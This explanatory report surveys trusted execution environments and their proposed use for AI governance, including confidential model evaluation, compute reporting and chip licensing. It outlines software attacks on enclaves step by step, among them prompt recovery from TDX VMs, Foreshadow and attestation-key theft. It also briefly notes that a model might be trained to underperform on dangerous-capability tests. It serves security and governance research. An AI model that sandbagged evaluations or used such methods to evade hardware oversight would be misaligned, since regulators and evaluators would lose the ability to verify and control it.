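# Independent security testing of trusted execution environments, from CPU enclaves to AI chips

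## What a trusted execution environment promises

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area of a computer whose code and data should stay safe from the rest of the machine, including the machine's operator. Intel and AMD build TEEs into their server processors, cloud companies rent them out, and NVIDIA has added one to its recent GPUs. The industry calls the use of TEEs confidential computing.

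TEEs address a problem that cloud computing has made common, in which one party needs the result of a computation and another party owns the computer. For example, a hospital may want to analyse patient records on a rented server. Encryption protects the records on the hospital's disks and as they cross the network. But an ordinary program can only work on readable data, so the server has to decrypt the records first, and anyone with enough access can then read them in its memory.

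On a rented server, several parties have that access. The hospital probably rents a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer that shares the physical one with other customers' VMs. A program called the hypervisor creates the VMs, divides memory and processor time among them, and can normally read everything inside them. The firmware, a lower layer of software, starts the machine and controls its parts. The cloud company controls all of this, and the software and the people in charge of it are usually called "the host". *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article about AMD's design, points out that a software bug, a malicious insider or a stray crash dump could expose the data, often without the customer finding out.

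A TEE lets the processor decrypt data and is meant to stop anyone else from accessing it. Homomorphic encryption, a purely mathematical alternative, keeps data encrypted even during computation, but *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* (Wilke, 2025) notes that its slowness has prevented wide use.

The Confidential Computing Consortium is an industry body of chip makers, cloud providers and software developers. Its *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines a TEE by three properties. Data confidentiality means that unauthorised parties cannot view data in use, data integrity means that they cannot add to, remove or alter that data, and code integrity means that they cannot add to, remove or alter the program. Unauthorised parties include system administrators, the infrastructure's owner and anyone else with physical access. The definition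 requires only "a level of assurance", and the stated aim is to make an attack uneconomical. The consortium acknowledges that nation states and some academic institutions may judge differently whether an attack is worthwhile.

### Isolation inside the processor

On a normal server, the operating system can read every program's memory, and the hypervisor can read every operating system's. With a TEE, the hypervisor still controls when each VM runs and how much memory it gets, but the processor prevents it from reading that memory.

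AMD's white paper (2020) on SEV-SNP, the company's TEE for whole virtual machines (VMs), describes a table with one entry for every 4-kilobyte page of memory. The entry records who owns the page: the hypervisor, a particular VM or the chip's own security processor. When software tries to write to a page, the processor checks the entry and blocks the write if the page belongs to someone else. The entry also holds the address at which the VM expects to find the page, so the hypervisor cannot swap pages without being detected.

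Intel's TDX attaches an ownership bit to each 64-byte block of memory, and a read from outside returns a fixed pattern instead of the contents. AMD's original SEV-SNP design does not block reads, because AMD reasoned that the hypervisor would get only encrypted bytes. Wilke and others later showed that an attacker can learn secrets just by watching those bytes change.

The host can see that the hospital's VM exists, how much memory it has and when it runs. It can also see everything the VM sends out, because a VM reaches disks and networks through shared pages that the TEE leaves unprotected. The hospital therefore has to encrypt its network traffic and its disk by ordinary means. The host should not be able to read the records themselves or the processor's intermediate results.

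### Encrypted memory

The ownership checks happen inside the processor, but the memory modules sit outside it, so someone who can open the case can bypass the checks. In a cold boot attack, for instance, the attacker chills the memory modules so they hold their contents after the power goes off, then reads them in another computer.

TEEs counter this with an encryption engine in the processor's memory controller, which encrypts data on its way to memory and decrypts it on the way back. In SEV-SNP and TDX, each VM gets its own random key, which the hardware prevents software from reading. A technician who steals a memory module from the hospital's server should find no readable data on it.

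Hiding data does not by itself protect its integrity or freshness. An attacker who cannot read a value can still overwrite it with junk, which violates integrity. Freshness means that a memory read returns the latest value written, not an older copy. Suppose a patient's record changes from "no known allergies" to "allergic to penicillin". An attacker who saved the old encrypted bytes could put them back, and they would still decrypt correctly because they were once genuine. This is called a replay attack.

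AMD's stated goal is that if a VM can read a private page at all, it must read the value it last wrote. SEV-SNP pursues this goal through the ownership table, which stops hostile software from writing to the VM's private pages. The memory encryption provides neither integrity nor freshness, as Wilke explains, so an attacker with direct access to the memory modules faces a much weaker defence than one who controls only the hypervisor.

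### Attestation

None of this helps the hospital unless it can tell that the protections are switched on. Linaro, an engineering organisation, gives the obvious trick: a malicious host could present a software emulator that looks like a TEE and protects nothing. Attestation, signed evidence from the hardware about what it is and which software it runs, is the answer to that. For the hospital it goes roughly like this:

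1. The hospital sends the host a starting image, meaning the operating system and the software that will receive the records. The host can read this image, so it must contain no secrets. While the host loads it, the TEE's trusted hardware or firmware computes a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the image.
2. The VM starts and generates a fresh pair of cryptographic keys. The hospital sends it a random number as a challenge. The VM then requests a report that combines the fingerprint, the firmware versions, the security settings, the challenge and the VM's new public key. The hardware signs the report with its attestation key.
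3. The hospital checks the signature against certificates from the chip maker. It compares the fingerprint with that of its own image, makes sure that the firmware is recent enough, and looks for its challenge in the report, which rules out an old report.
4. If everything matches, the hospital uses the VM's public key to send over the key that unlocks the records.

The host carries all of these messages and can read the image and the report, but not the key in the last step, because only the VM can decrypt it. If the host has tampered with the image, the fingerprint will not match and the hospital will send nothing.

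The hospital is the relying party, meaning whoever makes a decision based on attestation. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. A TEE removes the hypervisor and the cloud company's staff from that base, leaving the processor, the chip maker's firmware and whatever software the hospital itself put in the VM. The root of trust is the first component in the chain, and nothing else checks that it is correct. AMD uses a security processor for this, a small separate processor on the same chip that runs AMD's firmware and signs the reports. Intel's TDX relies on the processor itself and a signed software module from Intel.

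Both companies expect to find flaws in these components and plan for repairs. AMD derives each chip's attestation key partly from the firmware version, so that a chip running old firmware cannot be passed off as updated. Intel also describes creating a new attestation key after a security update to TDX. These schemes work as long as the keys stay secret. Anyone who steals an attestation key can sign a report about a machine with no protection, and steps 3 and 4 would proceed as usual.

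### From enclaves to confidential virtual machines

Intel released its first TEE for this kind of use, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), in 2015. SGX protects part of one program, called an enclave, and treats the rest of the program and the operating system as hostile. That keeps the trusted computing base small. For example, the hospital could protect just the few thousand lines of code that touch patient records and ignore bugs in everything else.

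Developers at first had to rewrite software to run in an enclave, and an enclave cannot contain a full operating system. Memory was also limited. The original SGX checked the integrity and freshness of all enclave memory with a tree of checksums, whose root stayed inside the processor. Every memory access required checking or updating a path through the tree, and Wilke puts the extra memory it needed at roughly 25%. Intel capped protected memory at 256 MB, shared among all enclaves on the machine. In 2021, a redesigned SGX for servers raised the limit to 512 GB per processor socket by dropping the tree, which also removed the cryptographic protection against altered or replayed memory.

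Cloud companies already ran everything in VMs, so AMD built its TEE around them. A confidential virtual machine protects a whole VM, including its operating system. AMD introduced the first version, SEV, in 2016, added protection for the processor's registers in 2017, and published SEV-SNP, with its ownership table, in 2020. Intel announced TDX in 2021, and processors with TDX became publicly available in December 2023. The selling point is "lift-and-shift", which means the hospital can move its existing server into a protected VM without changing the applications. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* reports slowdowns of about 4% on a standard processor benchmark and 2% on server-side Java.

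Convenience explains the move to confidential VMs better than security does. A confidential VM adds an entire operating system to the trusted computing base, and a bug anywhere in that system can let an attacker in. Programmers can also rewrite a small cryptographic library so that its timing and memory accesses don't reveal secrets, but doing the same for all the software in a VM is impractical.

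SGX is still in use. TDX uses an SGX enclave to sign its attestation reports, so a break in SGX can undermine trust in TDX.

### Reading a threat model

A threat model defines which attackers a design is meant to resist and which are out of scope. For the two versions before SEV-SNP, AMD assumed a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor, one with bugs but without bad intentions. AMD therefore did not claim that those versions would protect a hospital's data from a dishonest cloud company. For SEV-SNP, AMD assumes that the hypervisor is malicious and may conspire with other components.

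The table sets the main claims in AMD's white paper beside those that Intel makes for TDX.

| Attack | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hypervisor reads or alters the VM's private data | In scope | In scope |
| Attacker removes memory modules and reads them (cold boot) | In scope | In scope |
| Attacker tampers with memory traffic while the machine runs | Out of scope | Some defence claimed |
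| Attacker with physical access replays old memory contents | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Host refuses to run the VM | Out of scope | Out of scope |

Intel's "some defence" depends on a setting. A later edition of Intel's white paper describes a cryptographic integrity mode, which detects some physical tampering, and a logical integrity mode, which only stops software attacks. A buyer would have to know which mode the server uses.

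AMD also doesn't promise to protect against most side channels, which are leaks through by-products of computing such as timing or memory access patterns. It expects programmers to write sensitive code that avoids these leaks. This is a large exclusion for a hospital that moved its old software over unchanged, because that software may not have been written this way.

Physical attacks have caused the most open disagreement. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published TEE.fail, an attack that observes encrypted traffic on current servers through an interposer, a circuit placed between the processor and a memory module. Intel replied in its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks remain out of scope. AMD planned no fix for the same reason, according to The Hacker News (2025). Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objected that physical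 access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against."

AMD has a fair defence, since it excluded live attacks on the memory bus in writing five years earlier. Intel's defence is weaker because its TDX white paper claims some protection against attackers who capture memory contents at the interface, which is hard to reconcile with calling TEE.fail out of scope. Other descriptions of the technology go further than either vendor does, and someone who read only these would expect protection that the manufacturers disclaim. The Confidential Computing Consortium counts bus monitoring among the "basic physical attacks" that are in scope, though it warns that vendors differ in some areas. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* page opens by saying that TDX protects VMs from "physical attacks", without qualification.

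In a statement on two earlier interposer attacks, Intel advises relying parties to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust. It adds that a platform's owner can show which machines it controls by identifying their certificates during attestation. That may be enough for a hospital that trusts a big cloud company to guard its buildings and worries only about a rogue employee. It does little for a relying party that suspects the owner, as a regulator or treaty inspector might when using attestation to check on an AI developer.

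A valid signature shows a relying party that someone used a genuine attestation key, but not that the key has never leaked or that the chip isolates memory as its maker describes. For assurance on those points, the Confidential Computing Consortium lists third-party evaluation laboratories, the vendors' own statements, audits of open-source components and certification by standards bodies. TEE.fail tested the hardware more directly, by attacking it.

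## What AI governance would use GPU enclaves for

The hospital in the earlier example uses attestation to decide whether a rented machine is safe enough for its records, and a regulator would use it to decide whether to believe what an AI company reports about its computing. Regulators now mostly take the companies' word. The EU AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU, American and British approaches and found that none had an independent technical way to check the computing that developers report.

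Most proposals for such a check are based on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run large AI models. They focus mainly on NVIDIA's H100, the first GPU with a confidential computing mode. A GPU enclave consists of a GPU running in that mode and a confidential VM on the server's main processor.

### Reporting what the chips did

The simplest thing a chip could sign is a count of its own work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a meter that tracks clock cycles or another sign of activity, and a security module that signs each reading with a private key unique to the chip. A regulator with the matching public key could check the readings and add them up over a training run. The H100 already has counters for operations and memory traffic, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against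 a dishonest owner because firmware can access them and their designers meant them for debugging.

A more ambitious report would cover the content of the work, such as whether training excluded a prohibited dataset or whether a safety evaluation took place. The enclave would run the check and sign the result, which the regulator could read without seeing the data or the model.

If such a statement is false, the company escapes the duties that come with crossing the threshold, and the regulator never examines a model it should have. A company can also cheat with accurate meters by leaving some chips out of its report. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest that chips identify the other chips they connect to, which would show the regulator how big the cluster is. But they note that a company could split a training run across several clusters that look separate and use a few tampered chips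 to pass model updates between them. It would need to tamper with only those few, and the thousands of other chips would still sign accurate readings.

Chips could also sign evidence of where they are, which matters for export controls. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random challenge and times the signed reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip's key is nearby. The chip must be nearby too, unless someone has extracted the key. A smuggler who had done so could leave the key on a computer close to the landmark and ship the chip abroad. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports demonstrations of the method on H100s.

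### Testing a model without seeing it

If outside evaluators send their test questions through a company's normal interface, the company can read them, and the questions may end up in the training data of later models. If the evaluators ask instead for the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, the company risks losing its most valuable property. A GPU enclave could give the two sides a machine that neither can look into. The hardware signs a hash of the software in the enclave, and both sides check the signed hash before they send anything.

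OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which used public stand-ins for the secret material. GPT-2, an old model, replaced Anthropic's models, and five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio replaced the institute's tests. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using mock versions of both, and Anthropic and the institute reviewed and approved it. An H100 on Microsoft's cloud, paired with an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine, then received the actual GPT-2 and CAMEL-bio files over an encrypted channel and ran the evaluation.

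The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files and computing took 71 seconds, and agreeing on the code took the rest. The pilot showed that two organisations can work this way, but it didn't test security. The team set out to judge trust, ease of use and bureaucratic burden, and the enclave held nothing secret.

In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, on confidential questions from Singapore's AI Safety Institute and from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking body. AVERI, an auditing institute, ran the MLCommons questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the use of genuinely confidential assets as the central milestone, which the 2024 trial had not reached.

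A signed hash doesn't stop the approved software from copying the questions out. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026), the technical report on the Google pilot, describes a remedy. Both sides read and approve the code, and if the developer wants to hide part of it, a tool checks that the hidden part calls only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. In the pilot, though, Google could not rebuild all of the model's code from open-source parts, so AVERI could not inspect everything, but it accepted the arrangement. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

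Trask and colleagues argue that breaking an enclave would take collusion between the cloud company and the chip maker. In this case Google owned the model, ran the cloud and checked the evidence, so the evaluators relied heavily on Google to keep the test hidden from Google itself. The server also used Intel TDX, one of the technologies that the TEE.fail researchers attacked. The arrangement probably works well to prevent questions from accidentally entering training data, which was one of its aims, but it offers much less protection against a company determined to read the test.

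A false report could expose the evaluator's questions or the developer's weights. A company could also mislead the public by passing the test with a different model from the one it sells. To rule that out, the company would have to attest the model it deploys and show that it matches the one tested.

### Protecting weights from theft

When the aim is to protect weights, the developer is the relying party. It keeps the weights encrypted and releases the key only after checking a signed report, as the hospital did with its records. Commercial services already come close to this. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model inside a TDX virtual machine and publishes which versions of the model, software and system prompt it has approved. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with the security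 company Irregular, covers protecting both users' data and model weights.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests encrypting a model's weights so that only particular approved devices can decrypt them, and only with the developer's safeguards switched on. This could let a developer deploy a powerful model in a country it doesn't fully trust. But a thief would need only one false attestation report to get a complete copy of the weights, which nobody could then recall.

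### Licences and limits on the chip

In a licensing scheme, the regulator issues a cryptographically signed licence, and the chip checks the signature before operating. In the version O'Gara and colleagues describe, the licence expires after a set amount of computation and the owner has to apply for another. Ansari describes a scheme from RAND, an American research organisation, in which a chip without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal performance.

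The regulator relies on every chip to check licences properly and to count the computation it performs. An owner who forges a licence or resets the counter can train any model they like, and the regulator may have no sign that anything is wrong.

Petrie and colleagues propose dedicated hardware for this job, which they call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and could monitor all data and instructions going in and out. It could sign claims about a workload, or block the workload if the processor's owner or a group of governments had configured it to. A tamper-proof enclosure would surround both chips and wipe their keys if anyone tried to open it. The processor could also stop the AI chip from running unless a firmware update arrived every three months or so.

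One possible rule would halt training when a model scores too high on a test of dangerous capabilities. Even a secure enclave would not make the test reliable. Petrie and colleagues concede that a developer might train the model to do badly on it, and that this is very difficult to detect without looking closely at the model.

FlexHEG would be a new design, although early versions could borrow from existing confidential computing. Some work has used hardware already on sale. The Future of Life Institute's *Hardware backed compute governance* describes a proof of concept with the start-up Mithril Security for enforcing governance policies through secure hardware. It notes that few such projects exist.

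### Checking an agreement between states

Verifying a treaty would be the most demanding use of the hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) considers how rival states could check rules on AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips for months. The states would have to confirm that declared work matched its owner's description and that nobody was doing undeclared work elsewhere. Signed logs from the chips can help verify declared work and account for known data centres, but by themselves they can't reveal a hidden data centre whose chips don't produce signed logs.

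Baker and colleagues, who drew on 18 expert interviews, propose six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside the chips, such as confidential computing. Two use external devices, namely taps on the network between chips and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work.

They expect the on-chip layer to give the clearest view of what the chips are doing, but they also list severe security challenges, including that a state may not trust the suppliers. If China wanted to check an American developer, for example, its inspectors would depend on certificates from NVIDIA, an American company. The argument that the operator and the chip maker won't collude looks much weaker when both answer to the same government.

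A false statement could let one state race ahead while another holds back. Petrie and colleagues built a simple game-theoretic model of this. In the model, an agreement is stable if states can detect cheating early enough to keep the cheat's chance of winning the race at 75% or less, believe that an uncoordinated race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and value victory at less than 1.5 times the existing balance of power. The exact figures shouldn't carry much weight, but the emphasis on early detection seems right, because proof that a log was forged may be of little use two years later.

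### How ready the hardware is

Ansari rates 20 governance mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The table gives the ratings closest to the uses above.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
| --- | --- |
| On-site inspection | Currently deployable |
| Remote attestation with commercial TEEs | Near-term |
| Location checks in software | Near-term |
| Workload attestation with TEEs, at governance grade | Requires R&D |
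| Remote attestation that resists states with physical access | Requires R&D |
| On-chip metering of computation | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG-based claims | Requires R&D |

On this scale, "requires R&D" means that a mechanism is plausible but lacks working prototypes. Workload attestation received this rating a few months before the Google pilot attested a real workload on an H100. The rating still seems reasonable for frontier training, because the pilot covered one cooperative job on a single GPU, and O'Gara and colleagues note that frontier developers can use more than 100,000 H100s for training. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that GPU confidential computing did not yet support workloads spread over several GPUs, and that NVIDIA had suggested its next generation would. Trask and colleagues still name large confidential clusters as the next milestone.

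The researchers who made these proposals are cautious about them. Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get around the on-chip and external-device layers until research makes substantial progress. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some form of flexHEG is feasible, but warn that early versions may compromise on security and that a high standard of physical protection could take several years. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Wasil, Reed and colleagues had already cautioned in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that nobody had established how well some hardware-dependent methods work in practice.

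### What laws and official programmes require

None of the regimes in Ansari's survey relies on a GPU enclave. Executive Order 14110, the US order that made developers report large training runs, was revoked by a later order in January 2025.

The closest thing to a legal requirement is a bill in the US Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The May 2025 draft would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification on the chips it covers, but leaves the choice of technique open. The last action listed on FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Chip Security Act* (2025), is a 42–0 committee vote on March 26, 2026, to send a substitute text to the full House. Chipmakers would also have to report possible diversion, according to the Washington Examiner's editorial supporting the bill, *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

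Supporters and opponents of the Chip Security Act disagree about whether it would weaken the chips. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or geofencing. *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, argues that location checks are unreliable at scale and cites the Clipper chip, a US government encryption chip with a built-in backdoor, in which an AT&T researcher found a major flaw in 1994.

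Official work on confidential evaluation is at an earlier stage. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure AI evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

### When the operator is the adversary

In cloud computing, the operator usually wants the TEE to work, because it would lose customers after a theft. Since the operator guards the machine, a customer like the hospital may be able to tolerate the TEE's vulnerability to the physical attacks that vendors exclude from their threat models.

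In AI governance, the operator may be the party under inspection. It owns the chips, can take them apart, and may have years to practise attacks on spare ones before anyone asks for a report. For a report on computing use, hiding the data from the operator achieves nothing, because the workload is its own. The regulator needs a signing key that the operator can't extract and measurements that it can't alter.

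The next table shows what three kinds of attacker might do in each case.

| Use | Thief or rogue employee | Company that holds the chips | State that controls the site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting workloads | Has little to gain | Under-reports a training run | Helps a national developer hide a run |
| Checking location | Moves stolen chips | Resells chips to a banned buyer | Shields a smuggling network |
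| Confidential evaluation | Steals weights or questions | Reads the questions or swaps the model | Forces the operator to do either |
| Protecting weights | Copies the weights | Copies a model it hosts for someone else | Seizes the machines and extracts the weights |
| Licences and limits | Runs stolen chips without a licence | Exceeds its licence | Removes the limits from its whole stock |
| Agreement between states | Sells a signing key | Breaks the rules without its government's knowledge | Hides a national programme |

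Ansari also sorts attackers by their resources. Companies trying to dodge a rule would mostly tamper with firmware or disguise their workloads. Better-funded groups could buy equipment that recovers keys from a chip's power use or disturbs its voltage as it checks a licence. A state could edit a chip's circuits in a laboratory or plant a backdoor at the factory. According to a RAND report that Ansari quotes, the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack."

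Ansari argues that the protection can be imperfect, as long as it makes cheating cost companies more than compliance and leaves traces that inspectors can find if a state attacks its own chips. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Ansari adds that even a state could hardly edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time.

This argument is persuasive for licences, where the owner has to defeat every chip it wants to use. It is less persuasive for attestation, because anyone with a stolen key can sign any number of false reports until somebody notices and revokes the key. Inspectors could limit the damage by keeping a register that ties each key to one chip they have physically seen, so that someone with a stolen key could misreport only that chip, but they would need regular access to the data centre.

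## What a hostile host can read or alter through software

Since 2018, outside researchers have used software alone to steal signing keys and TEE-protected data from Intel processors, and to read and alter protected VMs on AMD processors. Software attacks don't require opening the machine, and they are easy to repeat, which matters when the attacker is a company with thousands of chips.

A TEE is unusually exposed to such attacks because it shuts the host out of its memory but still depends on the host to run the machine. The host decides when a protected VM runs and on which processor core, how fast that core works, where the VM's memory sits and when to interrupt it. The VM also shares the processor's caches with the host's software. A hostile host can therefore reduce background noise and take measurements whenever it likes, while a cloud customer spying on a neighbour through a side channel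 has none of these powers and must pick out a faint signal from the noise. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018) found that these privileges considerably widened the range of attacks on SGX.

### Watching which memory a program uses

The simplest leaks come from programs that access different parts of memory depending on the value of a secret. Suppose the hospital's software stores a bit *b* for each patient, set to 1 if an HIV test was positive and 0 if it was negative. To write a letter, the software reads template T₀ or T₁, depending on *b*. The two templates lie on different 4-kilobyte pages of memory.

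1. The host marks both pages as temporarily unavailable, as it might do when it rearranges memory.
2. The software tries to read a template. The processor stops it and tells the host which page it needs, an event known as a page fault.
3. The host makes the page available again, and the software carries on as if nothing had happened.

If the fault was on T₁'s page, then *b* = 1. A host that knows which page holds which template therefore learns the test result without decrypting anything.

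If both templates are on the same page, the host can't tell from the fault which one the software used, but it may still be able to tell from the cache. The processor caches recently used memory in 64-byte blocks called cache lines. By timing its own memory operations, the host can often work out which line the software has just used.

A programmer can stop both leaks by having the software always read both templates and compute (1 − *b*)·T₀ + *b*·T₁. The result is the correct template, and the host sees the same two reads whatever *b* is. Code is called constant-time or data-oblivious if neither its memory accesses nor its sequence of instructions depends on a secret. With this simple method, looking up one entry in a table of *n* entries takes *n* reads instead of one.

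On SGX and SEV-SNP, the host can withdraw pages directly. Intel tried to prevent this in TDX by putting the page tables, which record where each page is, under the control of the TDX module. This is signed Intel software that stands between the host and the VM. But *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) showed that the module still lets the host block and unblock pages, because cloud companies need this to move memory and whole VMs. A hostile host can use the same functions to record which pages a VM uses. The researchers also found three ways to observe single cache lines. In one of them, the host times a forbidden read. The read returns only zeros, but it takes longer if the VM has recently used that line.

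The team tried this on language models. Before a model processes a prompt, a tokenizer splits the text into short pieces called tokens and looks up a number for each one. The memory used in each lookup depends on the token, as with the hospital's templates, but the table for Meta's Llama 3.2 has 128,256 entries. The host first had to find the table in the VM's memory, which took about six hours and about 4,000 of its own prompts. After that, it could recover someone else's prompt from a single observation.

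Hornetz and colleagues tested 500 one-sentence questions on each of two models, using another language model to clean up the attack's output. They recovered 287 questions perfectly from Llama 3.2 and 316 from Google's Gemma 3. When the prompts were invented customer profiles, they recovered complete credit card details in 79% of cases on Llama and 94% on Gemma. The conditions favoured the attackers, since the VM had only one processor core and they had already located the table. But running the model on a confidential GPU wouldn't help, because tokenization normally happens on the main processor.

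This is a direct concern for confidential evaluation because an evaluator's secret test questions are prompts, and Google's pilot ran on a TDX server that Google controlled. The published attack may not work in that set-up, since it targeted llama.cpp, an open-source program, and Google's tokenizer may arrange its table differently. A server that accepts only the agreed questions would also make it harder for the host to send thousands of its own. Evaluators would still need to test whether the attack works before assuming their questions are safe.

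The researchers' remedy was a data-oblivious vocabulary table. It made lookups roughly 50 to 370 times slower, but they still took only microseconds, far less than the model's own computation with short prompts. Software inside the VM could also watch for an abnormal number of page faults. Removing the cache leaks completely would require hardware changes. Hornetz and colleagues found the leaks on all three generations of Intel server processor they tested, and in November 2025 they notified Intel and several AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

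### Foreshadow and transient execution

Careful programming can prevent leaks of this kind, but it offers much less protection against transient execution attacks. While a slow permission check is still under way, modern processors start on the instructions that follow, then discard the results if those instructions should never have run. However, any memory that the discarded instructions touched stays in the cache, where an attacker can detect it by timing memory accesses.

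*SgxPectre Attacks* (2018) used this effect to read enclaves whose memory accesses did not depend on secrets. The attack needed certain patterns in the enclave's code, but most of the libraries developers used to build enclaves contained them.

Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018), in *Foreshadow*, removed even that condition. Their attack reads an enclave's memory one byte at a time:

1. The attacker gets the secret into the first-level cache, the small store closest to the processor core. Enclave data is unreadable in main memory but readable in this cache. A hostile operating system can put it there through SGX's own mechanism for swapping pages in and out, even if the enclave never runs.
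2. The attacker's program tries to read the secret. SGX would normally return a dummy value, but the attacker has marked the page as absent, so an ordinary page fault takes precedence over the SGX check. Before the fault takes effect, the processor passes the real byte from the cache to the attacker's next instructions.
3. Those instructions use the byte, a number from 0 to 255, to choose one of 256 slots in the attacker's own memory, and read that slot. The processor then discards their results, but the slot remains in the cache. The attacker times a read of every slot, and the fast one gives the value of the byte.

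The last step uses the same method as the example of the hospital's two templates, but with 256 possibilities instead of two. Here the attacker supplies the leaky program, so writing the enclave's own code carefully doesn't prevent the leak.

In a later article, *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (2019), the team reported that an attacker who controlled the operating system could copy an enclave's entire memory and registers at any moment. A program without administrator rights could carry out the basic attack if the secret was already in the cache. The researchers also stole the attestation key from Intel's report-signing enclave and used it to sign counterfeit reports, which Intel's attestation service accepted. The victim would probably never find out, because the attack leaves no traces in typical log files.

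Intel confirmed that Foreshadow affected all SGX-enabled Core processors of the Skylake and Kaby Lake generations. Intel also found two related flaws that affected more than SGX. One could let a cloud customer's VM read data belonging to the hypervisor or other VMs on the same machine.

Two teams discovered Foreshadow independently and told Intel in January 2018. The fix combined an update to the processor's microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip, with patches to operating systems and hypervisors. Anjuna, a company that sells software for SGX, says the main change for enclaves is that the processor flushes its first-level cache whenever it leaves an enclave. Software then has to fetch its data again, which mostly slows programs that enter and leave enclaves often.

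The discoverers of Foreshadow called it an implementation bug that left the architecture of SGX intact. That description is fair, and Intel's ability to repair existing chips supports it. But a relying party depends on the actual chips, which have needed repair repeatedly. In November 2019, for example, Intel released a fix for another transient execution flaw, and researchers soon found it insufficient.

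Fixes for two later variants can slow software considerably. Load value injection, published in 2020, reverses Foreshadow. The attacker disturbs one of the enclave's own reads so that the enclave briefly computes with a value the attacker has planted, which can expose a secret. The defence inserts barriers into the enclave's code that stop the processor from working ahead after a read. In the researchers' tests, this slowed enclaves by a factor of 2 to 19. Downfall, published in 2023, exploits an instruction that collects scattered values from memory and can pick up data that other software on the same core, including an enclave, has left behind. Intel fixed it in microcode and warned that some workloads could lose up to half their speed.

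### Interrupting a TEE after every instruction

A program can make thousands of memory accesses between two of the host's measurements, which makes individual accesses hard to distinguish. The host can measure more finely by setting a timer that interrupts the TEE after each instruction, a technique called single-stepping. This also lets it count instructions. If a program takes 40 instructions when a secret bit is 1 and 38 when it is 0, the count reveals the bit even if both paths use the same memory.

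Researchers first developed single-stepping against SGX. In 2022, Intel and a group of academics released AEX-Notify, an extension that lets an enclave detect interruptions and defend itself. *SEV-Step* (2023) showed that a host could also single-step SEV-SNP virtual machines, and demonstrated the method on disk encryption. AMD's design had no known countermeasure at the time, and it lacks any trusted software between the hypervisor and the VM that could detect suspicious interruptions.

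TDX does have such a layer. After each interruption, the TDX module checks how far the VM has advanced and how much time has passed. If the pattern looks like single-stepping, the module runs the VM for a random number of further instructions, between 1 and 32, before returning control to the host.

Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth (2024), in *TDXdown*, defeated this defence in two ways. The first was to slow down the VM's processor core while the clock that the module consults kept its normal pace, so that a single instruction took long enough to avoid triggering the defence. They tested this on 1.26 million instructions and detected no errors in the count.

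In the second attack, the defence itself leaks information. To run the VM for, say, 20 extra instructions, the module enters it 20 times for one instruction each, and each entry touches the same piece of memory. The host can't read that memory, but it can count the entries by watching the cache.

An instruction count may sound harmless, but Wilke and colleagues used it to steal keys for ECDSA, a common type of digital signature. A signer with secret key *d* picks a fresh random number *k* for every signature and computes

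s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n,

where *h* is a hash of the message, *r* is a public value that depends on *k*, and *n* is a public constant. Anyone who learns *k* can rearrange the equation to get the key:

d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod n.

An attacker who collects a few bits of *k* from each of enough signatures can recover the rest using known mathematical methods.

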